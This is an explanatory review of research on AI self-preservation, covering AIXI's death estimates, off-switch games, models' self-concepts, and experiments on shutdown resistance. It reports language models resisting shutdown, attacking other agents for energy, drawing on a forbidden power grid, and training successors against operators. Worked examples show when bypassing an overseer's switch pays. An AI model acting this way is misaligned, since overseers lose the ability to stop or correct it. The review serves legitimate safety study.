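AIXI has to estimate the risk of death from experience, but it never observes its own death. Martin and colleagues compare the true, risky environment with a risk-free hypothesis, which makes the same predictions about what the agent will see if it survives but assigns death zero probability. Each time the agent survives a risk, the risk-free hypothesis gains weight relative to the true one. Only the agent's death could count in favour of the true hypothesis, and the agent can't learn from it.

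For example, suppose an agent starts out thinking it is equally likely to be in a world where each step carries a 10 per cent risk of death or in one that is completely safe. After surviving 10 steps, it puts the chance that it is in the risky world at 26 per cent, and the risk of dying on the next step at 2.6 per cent. After 50 steps, it puts that risk at about 0.05 per cent, even if the true risk is still 10 per cent. The estimate falls faster when the risky world is more dangerous. If the risk there were 50 per cent a step, the estimate would reach about 0.05 per cent after only 10 steps.

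The agent's reasoning here is correct. If equal numbers of agents started in the two worlds, more than 99 per cent of those still running after 50 steps would be in the safe one. The agent's confidence would seem misplaced only to someone who knew that it was in the dangerous world, where about 1 in 200 agents lasts 50 steps.

Martin and colleagues prove that, on the path it actually takes, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero in any computable environment, whatever the true risk. This result depends on AIXI's own starting weights and doesn't extend to actions the agent never takes. If jumping off a cliff means certain death and AIXI never jumps, it never learns whether the cliff is dangerous and may go on believing that it is. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes the same limit on everything AIXI learns. AIXI comes to predict the value of the actions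 it takes, but generally not the value of other actions.

We can infer from the ten-step example that two copies of the same program, facing the same danger, could protect themselves differently because of what happened to them earlier. Suppose an agent that cares only about its current task starts with even odds on whether the 0.3 threat is real. It estimates the risk at 0.15, so protection saves 1.35 and is worth the step it uses up. If it had already survived two such threats without protection, it would estimate the risk at 0.099, protection would save only 0.89, and the agent would go straight to work. An agent that protected itself from the start would never test the threat, so its estimate would stay at 0.15.

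Exploring more is a risky way to correct such beliefs. Ebtekar and Cohen cite a proof that any agent guaranteed to behave optimally in the long run in every environment of this general kind must eventually try every possible sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

### Ignorance instead of death

In their paper on ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability has anything to do with death. A hypothesis may stop making predictions because it is a poor hypothesis, even though the world continues. They say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying.

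One proposal is to treat missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next. The agent considers every probability distribution that fills in the missing part, and judges each action by the worst of them. If a hypothesis leaves 10 per cent of the probability missing, the agent assigns that 10 per cent to the future with the lowest possible rewards.

If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst future gives a reward of 0 forever, the same as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the death and ignorance readings then give every policy the same value. With other rewards the values can differ, as the safe and risky actions show. The values for ignorance after the subtraction are derived from Wyeth and Hutter's definition.

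| Reading of the missing probability | Safe | Risky | Safe, minus 3 | Risky, minus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, always worth 0 | 1 | 0.67 | −2 | −0.33 |
| Ignorance, lowest reward originally 0 | 1 | 0.67 | −2 | −2.33 |
| Ignorance, lowest reward originally 1 | 1 | 1.33 | −2 | −1.67 |

Under the ignorance reading, subtracting 3 lowers both values by 3, so it never changes the agent's choice. The agent no longer seeks an end when all its rewards are negative, because it expects the worst of those rewards to continue. But its choice now depends on what it believes the worst possible reward to be. If it believes that it can never receive less than 1, a gap in its predictions does little to deter it, and it takes the risky action even before the subtraction.

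Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify expecting the worst. Another option is to scale up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The agent would then never expect its percepts to stop. In the example, it would value the risky action at 2 and always choose it, although this would be a serious mistake if the missing 50 per cent were the chance of death.

They also extend AIXI to goals other than reward. Under the death reading, the designer must then specify the value of a history that ends early, and so sets V_off explicitly instead of letting the reward scale determine it.

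Ebtekar and Cohen treat the value of a missing percept as a choice. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that rewards as low as −L are possible. After a long run of high rewards, it avoids anything new, because a new situation might bring the large loss. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever it expects a bad enough future. They give missing percepts a value of 0 but expect their results to hold for any value from −L to 1. Across that range, the agent's attitude to shutdown would vary from regarding its end as equal to the worst possible future, at −L, to regarding it as equal to the best, at 1.

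Suppose the value is −L, with L = 19, and the agent otherwise expects rewards of 1. If an immediate shutdown becomes at least 10 per cent likely and the agent can do nothing about it, the mentor takes over. If the agent knows a reliable way to block the shutdown, it still expects a good future, so it keeps control and blocks the shutdown. Ebtekar and Cohen's safety theorem limits this behaviour, because the agent won't be the first to do anything that a short program could recognise as new. If no mentor has ever interfered with the off switch, the agent shouldn't be the first to do so.

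### An agent that predicts its own actions

In their other 2025 paper, Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct way to make AIXI less dualist. Their "joint AIXI" treats its actions and percepts as a single sequence and predicts both with the same hypotheses. Researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that this would fail.

Wyeth and Hutter show that joint AIXI can fail to predict its percepts even in an extremely simple environment, where each percept is a copy of the action before it. For some sequences of actions, the probability it gives to the correct percepts falls towards zero. Ordinary AIXI does not have this problem. Joint AIXI does because its hypotheses gain weight by predicting the agent's actions well, even if they are worse at predicting what those actions lead to.

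The proof assumes that an adversary chooses the troublesome action sequences, which are uncomputable. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose them itself. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that scaling the probabilities up so that they sum to 1 solves the problem in every deterministic environment that the model allows, even with an adversary. It is not known whether this also works when the environment involves chance.

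Neither result is about survival, but both conflict with Martin and colleagues' work, in which the missing probability is AIXI's only built-in representation of its end. Scaling up the probabilities removes that representation, so the designer of a joint AIXI repaired in this way would need to add an "off" state.

An agent that predicts its own actions could in principle learn that certain events change them. If an engineer's adjustments regularly led to unusual choices, joint AIXI could learn the pattern, whereas ordinary AIXI has no hypotheses about where its actions come from. Wyeth and Hutter prefer reflective AIXI, a variant whose hypotheses can include agents as complex as itself. Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and they say it's unclear how it would handle improving its own design.

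### How much carries over to limited agents

Ring and Orseau study uncomputable agents because only these can be guaranteed to find the best strategy. Martin and colleagues say that it would be naive to expect all agents to behave like the ones they analyse, and that computable agents may differ in ways their analysis misses. How much of this work applies to computable agents depends on which part of the argument requires unlimited computing power.

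Any agent that adds up rewards has to give its own end some value, V_off, as the calculation for the chess robot did, and the choice of value matters. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) reports simulations of a simple agent that moves around a grid and needs energy to stay alive. In some settings without a penalty for dying, the agent came to rate being nearly out of energy above having full energy, and it behaved randomly and self-destructively. With a large penalty, it lived far longer but kept to a much smaller part of the grid and did almost the same thing every time. With a penalty about a fourteenth as large, it survived and explored.

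The growing belief in safety also requires only that the learner see no runs except its own. But developers train many limited agents on large numbers of runs, including some that ended early, so these agents can learn what leads to shutdown. An agent that keeps learning after its release, without access to other agents' records, is closer to AIXI's situation.

Ring and Orseau's equivalence is the hardest result to apply to limited agents. A limited agent would have to discover that it could falsify its reward, work out how, and judge that this was worth the computation. It would also have to care about the reward signal itself, which training doesn't guarantee. Even then, protection would take computation and time, though it would no longer require giving up reward.

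A limited agent may also endanger itself. Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of each change and judges them by its current goal. An agent with unlimited computing power can anticipate those consequences, but a limited one may delete a part of its program that seems to waste memory, then stop running and receive no more percepts.

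## Limited self-models and what an agent counts as itself

An agent that deletes part of its own program by mistake has a poor self-model that doesn't represent what that part does. A better self-model would prevent the mistake, but it could also give the agent new reasons to protect itself. How strong those reasons are depends on what the agent knows about its own limits and on what it counts as itself.

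### Learning what damage and extra compute are worth

Bill Hibbard proposed a "self-modeling agent" in 2014 to deal with a gap in the usual way of planning. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, starts with an agent that plans only over its actions and observations. It computes the value of a history h like this:

v(h) = u(h) + γ × (the highest v(ha) for any action a)

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) × v(hao)

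Here u is the agent's utility function, γ is its discount factor, and ρ(o | ha) is the probability it assigns to observation o after history h and action a. The agent uses the same predictor ρ and the same list of possible actions for every future step, so it cannot represent that an action now might improve its later predictions, add to its later options, or damage its ability to choose.

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and has a discount factor of 0.9, so its future is worth 10. It could spend one step, earning nothing, to install a processor that would improve its decisions and raise its earnings to 1.2 per step. Installing the processor is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the agent should do it. But if the agent assumes it will make its later choices with its present abilities, it values the installation at only 0.9 × 10 = 9 and keeps working. It can't fix this by simulating what it would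 do with the processor, because the simulation would need computing power the agent doesn't have yet.

Hibbard's solution is for the agent to learn from its own record instead of planning forward:

1. The agent goes back over its history and adds up the discounted utility that followed each past action.
2. It divides each sum by 1 − γⁿ, where n is the number of steps in the sum. This scales a short record up to the value an endless one would have. Three steps that earn 1 each, for example, add up to 2.71, and dividing by 0.271 gives 10.
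3. It learns a model that predicts these values from its actions. In a fuller version, the model also uses its observations.
4. It takes the action with the highest predicted value.

The agent looks only one action ahead, but the records reflect everything that followed each action, including changes in how well it could think. Hibbard argues that this is not circular, because an agent with limited history and resources learns only an approximate model of itself.

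Hibbard slightly overstates the limits of ordinary planners. A designer can add an "off" state by hand, as in the chess robot's calculation, and AIXI can predict that its percepts will stop. His argument is stronger for partial damage, such as a slower processor or a corrupted memory, which can take too many forms for a designer to list.

The self-model in this construction is also very limited. Hibbard compares his agent to DeepMind's Atari player, which learned the value of its moves from experience. Such a system can learn that some actions lead to lower scores without having a concept of itself.

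### From a self-model to protective action

Hibbard writes that agents will choose to protect themselves if they account for their vulnerability, and will choose to increase their resources if they account for their resource limits. His own construction shows that this requires more than a self-model.

In the processor example, Hibbard's formula values installing the processor above ordinary work only if the record covers at least nine steps. The agent earns nothing on the step when it installs the processor, and with a three-step record the formula values the installation at 7.6, compared with 10 for ordinary work.

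The agent also needs experience of the relevant actions, since it doesn't work out from its self-model alone that it should protect itself. Hibbard proposes a training stage in which developers force damage, self-protection and self-improvement on the agent so that it learns their effects. The agent may choose such actions freely only after this stage.

Whether the agent learns to avoid damage depends on how much the damage reduces its earnings and whether it is repaired during training. Suppose the agent faces a single 30 per cent risk of damage that would permanently halve its earnings, and can avoid it by spending a step taking cover. Working is worth 1 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5) = 8.65 and taking cover is worth 9, so it should take cover. If the damage reduced its earnings by only a fifth, working would be worth 9.46 and it should accept the risk. If the damage halved its earnings but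 developers always repaired it after one step in training, the agent would learn to value working at about 9.87, and would keep taking the risk even when nobody was going to repair the damage.

Permanent shutdown is even harder to learn about because, as with AIXI, the agent's own record can't include it. We can therefore predict that an agent with only its own record will learn to avoid recoverable damage more readily than permanent shutdown.

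An agent has more reason to seek compute when it has competitors. Hibbard simulated pairs of agents playing matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each agent stored its opponent's behaviour in a table that grew when the agent won and shrank when it lost. The tables started at equal size, but over a wide range of settings, one agent eventually got all the resources and the other never recovered. The contest became stable when the agents made random moves more often, because no amount of compute helps to predict a fair coin. An agent that knows a rival can predict it may therefore do better to act randomly than to seek a larger computer.

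Hibbard warns against building a rule of self-protection into an agent. An agent with such a rule might see people as potential threats and disable them as a precaution. An agent that instead weighs the expected value of protecting itself will sometimes find that it isn't worthwhile.

### When the environment computes the agent

Hibbard's agent still treats its present program as the thing to improve. Orseau and Ring drop this starting point in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). In their earlier work on the delusion box, an infinitely fast computer outside the environment ran the agent's code. In the 2012 paper, the environment stores the code, runs it and determines what program comes next.

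There are then no separate actions and observations, only a sequence of programs π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on. The value of a sequence so far is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

where ρ is the probability that the environment produces πₜ next, γₜ is the weight of that step, and u is the utility of the sequence. The best agent is the starting program with the highest value, among those short enough for its programmers to write.

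This formula does not reward a later program for resembling π₁. Suppose the utility is the amount of work done over ten steps. A program that stays the same does 10 units. A program that spends the first step replacing itself with one that works 1.5 times as fast leads to 13.5 units, so it is the better starting program. The utility of the survival agent described earlier would give staying the same a score of 10 and self-replacement a score of 1.

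Orseau and Ring illustrate terminal self-continuation with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a block of cells, and its utility is 1 while a particular pattern in the block, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so the best starting program is the one that avoids them for longest. The agent may have to learn about its surroundings, but it needs no internal statement of its goal. If the utility were the number of cells switched on in the whole grid, the best starting program might soon turn into something else.

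"Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" leaves open which part of the computation is the agent and what it means for an agent to live or die. It also acknowledges that we know too little about ρ, its model of our universe. Hibbard objects that without a way to calculate ρ, the framework can't serve as the basis for a solution. The framework is more useful for showing that a prediction about "the agent's survival" is incomplete until someone specifies what has to survive.

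### Agents that are smaller than their world

An agent inside its environment can't represent everything that matters to it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for an agent that its environment simulates. The agent has a finite number of internal states, so however large it is, there are patterns of behaviour it can't produce. The environment has no such limit. A full copy of the agent's memory would fill that memory, so its self-model must usually leave things out.

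Lewandowski and colleagues propose a goal called interactivity, which measures how much an agent's past helps to predict its otherwise complex future behaviour:

interactivity = complexity of future behaviour − its complexity given past behaviour

In one test, agents observed only their own actions and were trained to make those actions complex but predictable. Among simple linear networks, larger ones sustained higher interactivity. Standard nonlinear networks failed to produce actions with any predictable structure, even though they fully controlled what they observed.

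We can derive a prediction about survival from the paper's main results, although the results themselves don't concern it. In the practical version of interactivity, an agent that stops learning scores zero from then on. If developers froze its learning but left it running, it would lose as much by its own goal as if they switched it off. It would therefore have a reason to resist being frozen, even though freezing doesn't look like a shutdown.

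*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes an agent that predicts its own actions together with its percepts, as Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI does, but the paper focuses on other agents. Copies of one base model tend to behave alike, so an agent's own choice is evidence about what the other copies will do. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed will defect, because it does better by defecting whatever the other does, while an agent that expects the other to choose as it does will cooperate, because both do better when both cooperate.

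This can change the earlier prediction about four copies that have four steps each and share one off switch. In that prediction, no copy guarded the switch for the sake of its own work, so each could expect to do 3.1 steps of work. Now suppose the copies expect one another to follow the same rule. If they all guard, each does only 3 steps, but if each guards with a probability of about 35 per cent, each can expect to do about 3.5. Predicting themselves would therefore make these copies more likely to protect the pool, even though each still values only its own work.

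### Four things a language model could count as itself

In most animals, the body, the memories and the ongoing process stay together, but in a language model they are separable. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that the process generating a conversation can end, software can later reconstruct the conversation, and the same weights can serve many conversations at once. The character a user talks to may seem continuous mainly because the surrounding software keeps reassembling it. Philosophers also disagree about how to draw the agent's boundary. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) discusses two views. On one, a change of model breaks the continuity of a conversation, even if the user notices nothing. The other groups together all stretches in which the same model plays the same character.

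These boundaries lead to different predictions about shutdown. The table shows what four events would mean for an agent, depending on what it counts as itself.

| What the agent counts as itself | One conversation ends | All runs stop, weights kept | Weights deleted, successor released | Whole model line deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current run | End | End | End | End |
| All running copies | Small loss | End | End | End |
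| The stored weights | No loss | Pause | End | End |
| The model line | No loss | No loss | Continues | End |

Suppose an agent scores 1 for each step on which whatever it counts as itself continues. In the ten-step example, a 0.3 risk to the current run is an expected loss of 2.7 if the agent identifies with that run. If it identifies equally with a thousand running copies, the loss is 0.0027. If it identifies with its weights, it loses nothing, so it might be indifferent to every ordinary shutdown but still give up a great deal to prevent the weights from being deleted.

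Differences in what an agent counts as itself matter most when self-continuation is a terminal goal. An agent that cares only about the work would accept a good successor whether or not it counted that successor as itself, unless it trusted other systems less than itself.

### What language models identify with

Researchers have begun to change what a model counts as itself and measure the effect. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, the largest such test covered here, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models to identify with their weights, their current run, their model line, their goal or their preferences. The 1,200 training dialogues for each identity stated what "I" refers to and when it ends. Hao and Ho filtered out anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement.

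They then asked each model to approve or decline a change to its own deployment, such as replacing its parameters and deleting every copy of the old ones. They told each model that the alternatives met the team's requirements equally well, and left the decision to the model. The table gives average rejection rates, calculated from Hao and Ho's results for each model.

| Trained identity | Change that would end it | Untrained models | Models with this identity | Models with the other four identities |
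|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Replace the parameters | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| Current run | Restart the process | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Model line | Retire the line | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Goal | Replace the goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Preferences | Replace the preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

Hao and Ho report average increases of 8 to 52 percentage points over the untrained models, but their model-by-model results produce roughly those figures only in comparisons with the other trained versions. Compared with untrained models, resistance rose clearly for the weights, the current run and the model line, but not for the goal or the preferences. One of the untrained models also refused to decide in most cases, which makes the baseline less reliable. The safest reading is that training on an identity changed which losses the models objected to, and often made them object less to the rest.

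Models trained to hold different identities differed more sharply when they were offered replacement. Hao and Ho proposed to shut a model down, delete its parameters and give its work either to an identical deployment or to an unrelated one. Models trained to identify with their weights approved the identical replacement 74 per cent of the time and the unrelated one 18 per cent of the time. Those trained to identify with the current run approved them only 11 and 5 per cent of the time, respectively. This matches the prediction for agents that value the continuation of different things. Models without this training hardly ever described an identical deployment as themselves, and they were slightly more willing to be replaced by the unrelated system (58 per cent) than by the identical one (47 per cent).

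The evidence on replication is more mixed. When asked to approve an extra copy of themselves that would not help with the task, untrained models agreed 15 per cent of the time on average. Models trained to have one of the four identities that can exist in several places agreed 42 to 53 per cent of the time. But in Gemma, one of the five models, approval fell from 69 per cent before training to between 3 and 12 per cent after it.

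Hao and Ho also let the models configure a successor. Untrained models almost always chose one that would follow the operator. Models that identified with the model line, the goal or their preferences did so less than half the time, and in most other cases they trained the successor as their own continuation. The prompt left this choice to the model, although Hao and Ho describe it as going against the operator's instruction. In another test, the models usually passed on whatever they identified with. Three of the five models also configured the successor of an unrelated system, and after identity training their choices were almost the same as for their own successor. This suggests a general preference for continuity as much as a preference for continuing themselves.

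All these results are answers to multiple-choice questions. The models had no tools and nothing to give up to protect themselves. The training defined what would count as the model's end, and models trained on a lot of human writing may simply associate endings with something to decline. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

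Related studies suggest the same. According to Hao and Ho, Douglas and colleagues (2026) used prompts to change models' identities and argue that this can affect behaviour as much as changing their goals. Chua and colleagues (2026) trained models to claim to be conscious, and the models developed new preferences about shutdown, deletion and monitoring. Lehr and colleagues (2025) found that language models strongly favour themselves, though earlier research had found them poor at recognising their own writing. A model's attachment to "itself" may therefore depend more on the label than on any accurate self-model.

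### Why a fallible agent may keep its off switch

So far, better self-knowledge has mostly given agents more to protect, but an agent that knows it makes mistakes may also value someone who can stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to serve a person but is unsure what the person wants. The robot can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

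Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and being off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the overseer knows whether the action is good or bad and always decides correctly, deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains 4 in expectation by leaving its off switch alone, because the overseer allows the good action and prevents the bad one.

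If the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case, deferring yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Deferring is better than acting as long as e, the overseer's error rate, is below 40 per cent. With equal stakes on both sides, the overseer only has to be wrong less often than the robot would be, so a robot that is 95 per cent sure of its action should defer only to an overseer who errs less than 5 per cent of the time.

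Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and does strictly better if the action might be either good or bad. For less reliable people, they assume that the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the robot's next best choice is then

σ² × (the overseer's responsiveness) − |μ| × (the chance of being overruled)

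A robot has more reason to defer when it is uncertain about an action's value and its overseer is responsive. Responsiveness is how much more likely the overseer becomes to allow an action as its value rises. The robot has less reason to defer when it strongly expects the action to be good or bad. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not let the toddler switch it off, because the car has little uncertainty about what to do and the toddler can't judge its driving. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

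An inaccurate self-model can lead a robot to act when it should defer to its overseer. Suppose a right action is worth 10, a wrong one −10 and a blocked one 0. The robot is right 60 per cent of the time but estimates that it is right 95 per cent of the time, and its overseer errs 10 per cent of the time. The robot calculates an expected value of 9 for acting and 8.5 for deferring, so it acts. Acting averages only 2, whereas deferring would average 5. A self-model that included the robot's past mistakes would make it more likely to defer. But designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

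A robot's incentive to leave its off switch alone can also disappear as it learns. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a robot that infers someone's taste in risotto from choices between recipes with different amounts of butter. The paper shows that the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences, and this uncertainty shrinks as it sees more choices. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an AI agent might not value learning at all, or might doubt that deferring will teach it what people really want.

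Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot might learn in another way, by disabling the switch and gathering information before it decides. If finding out the truth for itself reduced its payoff by 1, it would end up with 5, which is better than deferring to anyone who errs more than 10 per cent of the time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a related point about an agent that treats its goal as settled. If the agent sees human intervention only as interference that can't teach it anything or correct any mistake, the off-switch game gives it no reason to defer.

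People may also lack information that the agent has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that wants to run a program to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system is installed, and the assistant knows which version the program suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

| Operating system | Older program | Newer program |
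|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to allow the program only on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. If the assistant runs the older program without asking and waits only with the newer one, the average rises to 1.75. Bypassing the user is best here even though the user is perfectly rational and wants the same thing as the assistant. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less.

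The off-switch game covers a single action and leaves out any work the agent could do later. Suppose the agent in the first example could go on to do work worth 9, and pressing the switch would end its run for good. Acting now yields 2 + 9 = 11. Deferring to a perfect overseer yields 0.6 × 19 = 11.4, because stopping the bad action also ends the later work. Deferring is then better only if the overseer errs less than about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent in the first example. If the overseer could cancel the action and leave the agent running, the limit would return to 40 per cent. An agent that knows it is fallible therefore has a much stronger reason to preserve a veto or a pause button than to preserve a switch that ends its run.

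## Experiments with language models and simulated agents

None of the experiments below varies all four limits on the same agent. Most put a language model in a short scenario that includes a threat to stop it, and count how often it tries to keep running. The prompt's wording matters a great deal because it may supply the threat, the goal and sometimes an instruction to survive.

### Scarcity in simulated worlds

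Sugarscape is a classic computer simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) built a similar world and tested eight language models as its agents. An agent can collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take what it has. It uses 1 unit of energy to stay where it is and 2 to move, and it dies when its energy runs out. The researchers tightened or loosened this survival constraint by changing how much energy was available.

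In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no more to collect. An agent that stayed still would last about 20 steps, and killing the other could almost double that. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50 per cent, and the other five models in none. One attacker wrote, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials.

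All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of the six trials, but in only one when Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt. A difference that large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. With the same addition, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from three attacks to none, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at three.

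Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since it mostly stopped attacking when the prompt described a game. But the models may only have written what a character would do in each kind of scene. The prompt contains no instruction to survive, but it does state that agents die without energy and can kill for it. The example prompt in the paper also includes the agent's age in "steps survived" and a request for its "thoughts and feelings". The two-agent test includes no task, so the classic argument that agents seek survival as a means to their goals doesn't apply.

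In another test, the researchers told each agent to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models did so in every trial. When the route crossed a poison zone, three of those seven complied in only a third of trials, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still always complied. But the prompt also said that an agent that stepped on the poison would die soon, so an agent that cared only about the treasure might have stayed away because it expected to die before reaching it. In a clearer test, the researchers would tell the agent that it would live long enough to collect the treasure.

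*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) describes DECIDE-SIM, a simulation in which agents are told that their primary goal is to survive for 13 turns. It therefore shows how models pursue survival when assigned it as a goal, but not whether they would pursue it as a means to something else. Each run has four copies of one model, and each copy uses 1 unit of power per turn. The agents can draw on a shared battery, give power to one another, or take 10 units at a time from a grid that supplies hospitals and homes. The prompt forbids using the grid and describes it as a major ethical violation. The researchers ran each of 11 models ten times at each of three supply levels.

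At the highest level of supply, each agent starts with 30 units and needs only about 12.5, so it never has to find more. Agents running on Qwen 2.5 72B still used the forbidden grid an average of 19.7 times per run. At the lowest level, where each agent starts with 10 units, they used it an average of 31.3 times. Scarcity increased this use by about 60 per cent, but most of it occurred even when the agents had more than they needed.

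The agents needed far less power than this to survive. Even at the lowest level of supply, all four could have survived by using the grid once each, or not at all if they had shared the battery equally. The Qwen agents used the grid about eight times as often as they would have needed to without the battery. They may have failed to work out how much power they needed, or followed a simple rule that more is safer. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the grid at any level of supply. Five of the 11 models changed their use of the grid significantly as supply changed.

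Small changes to the prompt had large effects here too. Mohammadi and Yavari built a system that told agents they felt guilty after using the grid. At the lowest level of supply, it reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash's use of the grid from 69 per cent of turns to 16 per cent. Three sentences about guilt and connection in the starting prompt worked just as well for that model. They worked less well for Qwen, whose use fell from 60 per cent to 40 per cent with the sentences and to 13 per cent with the full system. *Survival Games* (2025) compares a prompt that asks a robot to keep everyone alive with one that stresses the robot's own survival. A language model controls the robot, which shares the simulation with two humans who follow fixed rules. According to Mohammadi and Yavari, the models' behaviour in that study depended heavily on the prompt, although each combination had only three runs.

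Neither Masumori and Ikegami nor Mohammadi and Yavari compared agents that expected a short run with agents that expected a long one. So neither study tested the prediction that an agent short of resources will avoid risks when it has a long future and take them when it has a short one.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known shutdown experiment comes from Palisade Research. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. The comparisons he describes changed the instructions but not any of the four limits.

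Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when it was also told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2 per cent when told that this instruction took priority over all others. Chin, however, reports a rate of about 90 per cent for Grok 4 under a strengthened instruction. Palisade varied where the instruction appeared as well as its wording, which may explain the difference.

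Whether the models had finished the task also affected whether they complied with shutdown. Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the experiment and asked three models to shut down only after they had submitted their answers. All three complied in every run, with at least 500 runs per model.

Chin also reports that models resisted more when Palisade told them they would never run again. Palisade called this survival behaviour, but an agent that cared only about its task might also resist more, because it has more reason to resist a permanent shutdown than a pause.

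Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven newer models on more ordinary work. They cut off recordings of coding agents partway through, added a request to stop, and recorded what the model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask a controller to check whether the request carried the operator's digital signature. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They tested each model on 50 tasks from each source, using six wordings of the request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

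The table gives the percentage of tests in which each model failed to stop. The last two columns each cover 300 tests per model, in which the model had no way to check the signature.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
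| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 11.0 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 3.7 | 23.0 |

These rates are far below those in Palisade's basic experiment, where the models received a warning but no instruction to comply. They also varied with whether a model could tell who was asking. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 ignored 23 per cent of requests whose sender it couldn't verify and none of those whose sender it could. Ignoring a stop message can be sensible, because someone may have planted it. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 and Qwen for none.

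Some models carried on even after the controller had confirmed the signature. This happened in about 0.2 per cent of all tests on SWE-bench, 0.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 0.9 per cent on SWE-chat. The SWE-chat figure may overstate the problem, because in nearly a fifth of those failures the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

Most failures on the two benchmarks were also less serious than those in Palisade's experiment. The models usually continued the task, whereas Palisade's models took protective action by interfering with the shutdown itself. But ShutdownMod can't detect an agent that prevents a shutdown request from arriving. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would count as fully compliant.

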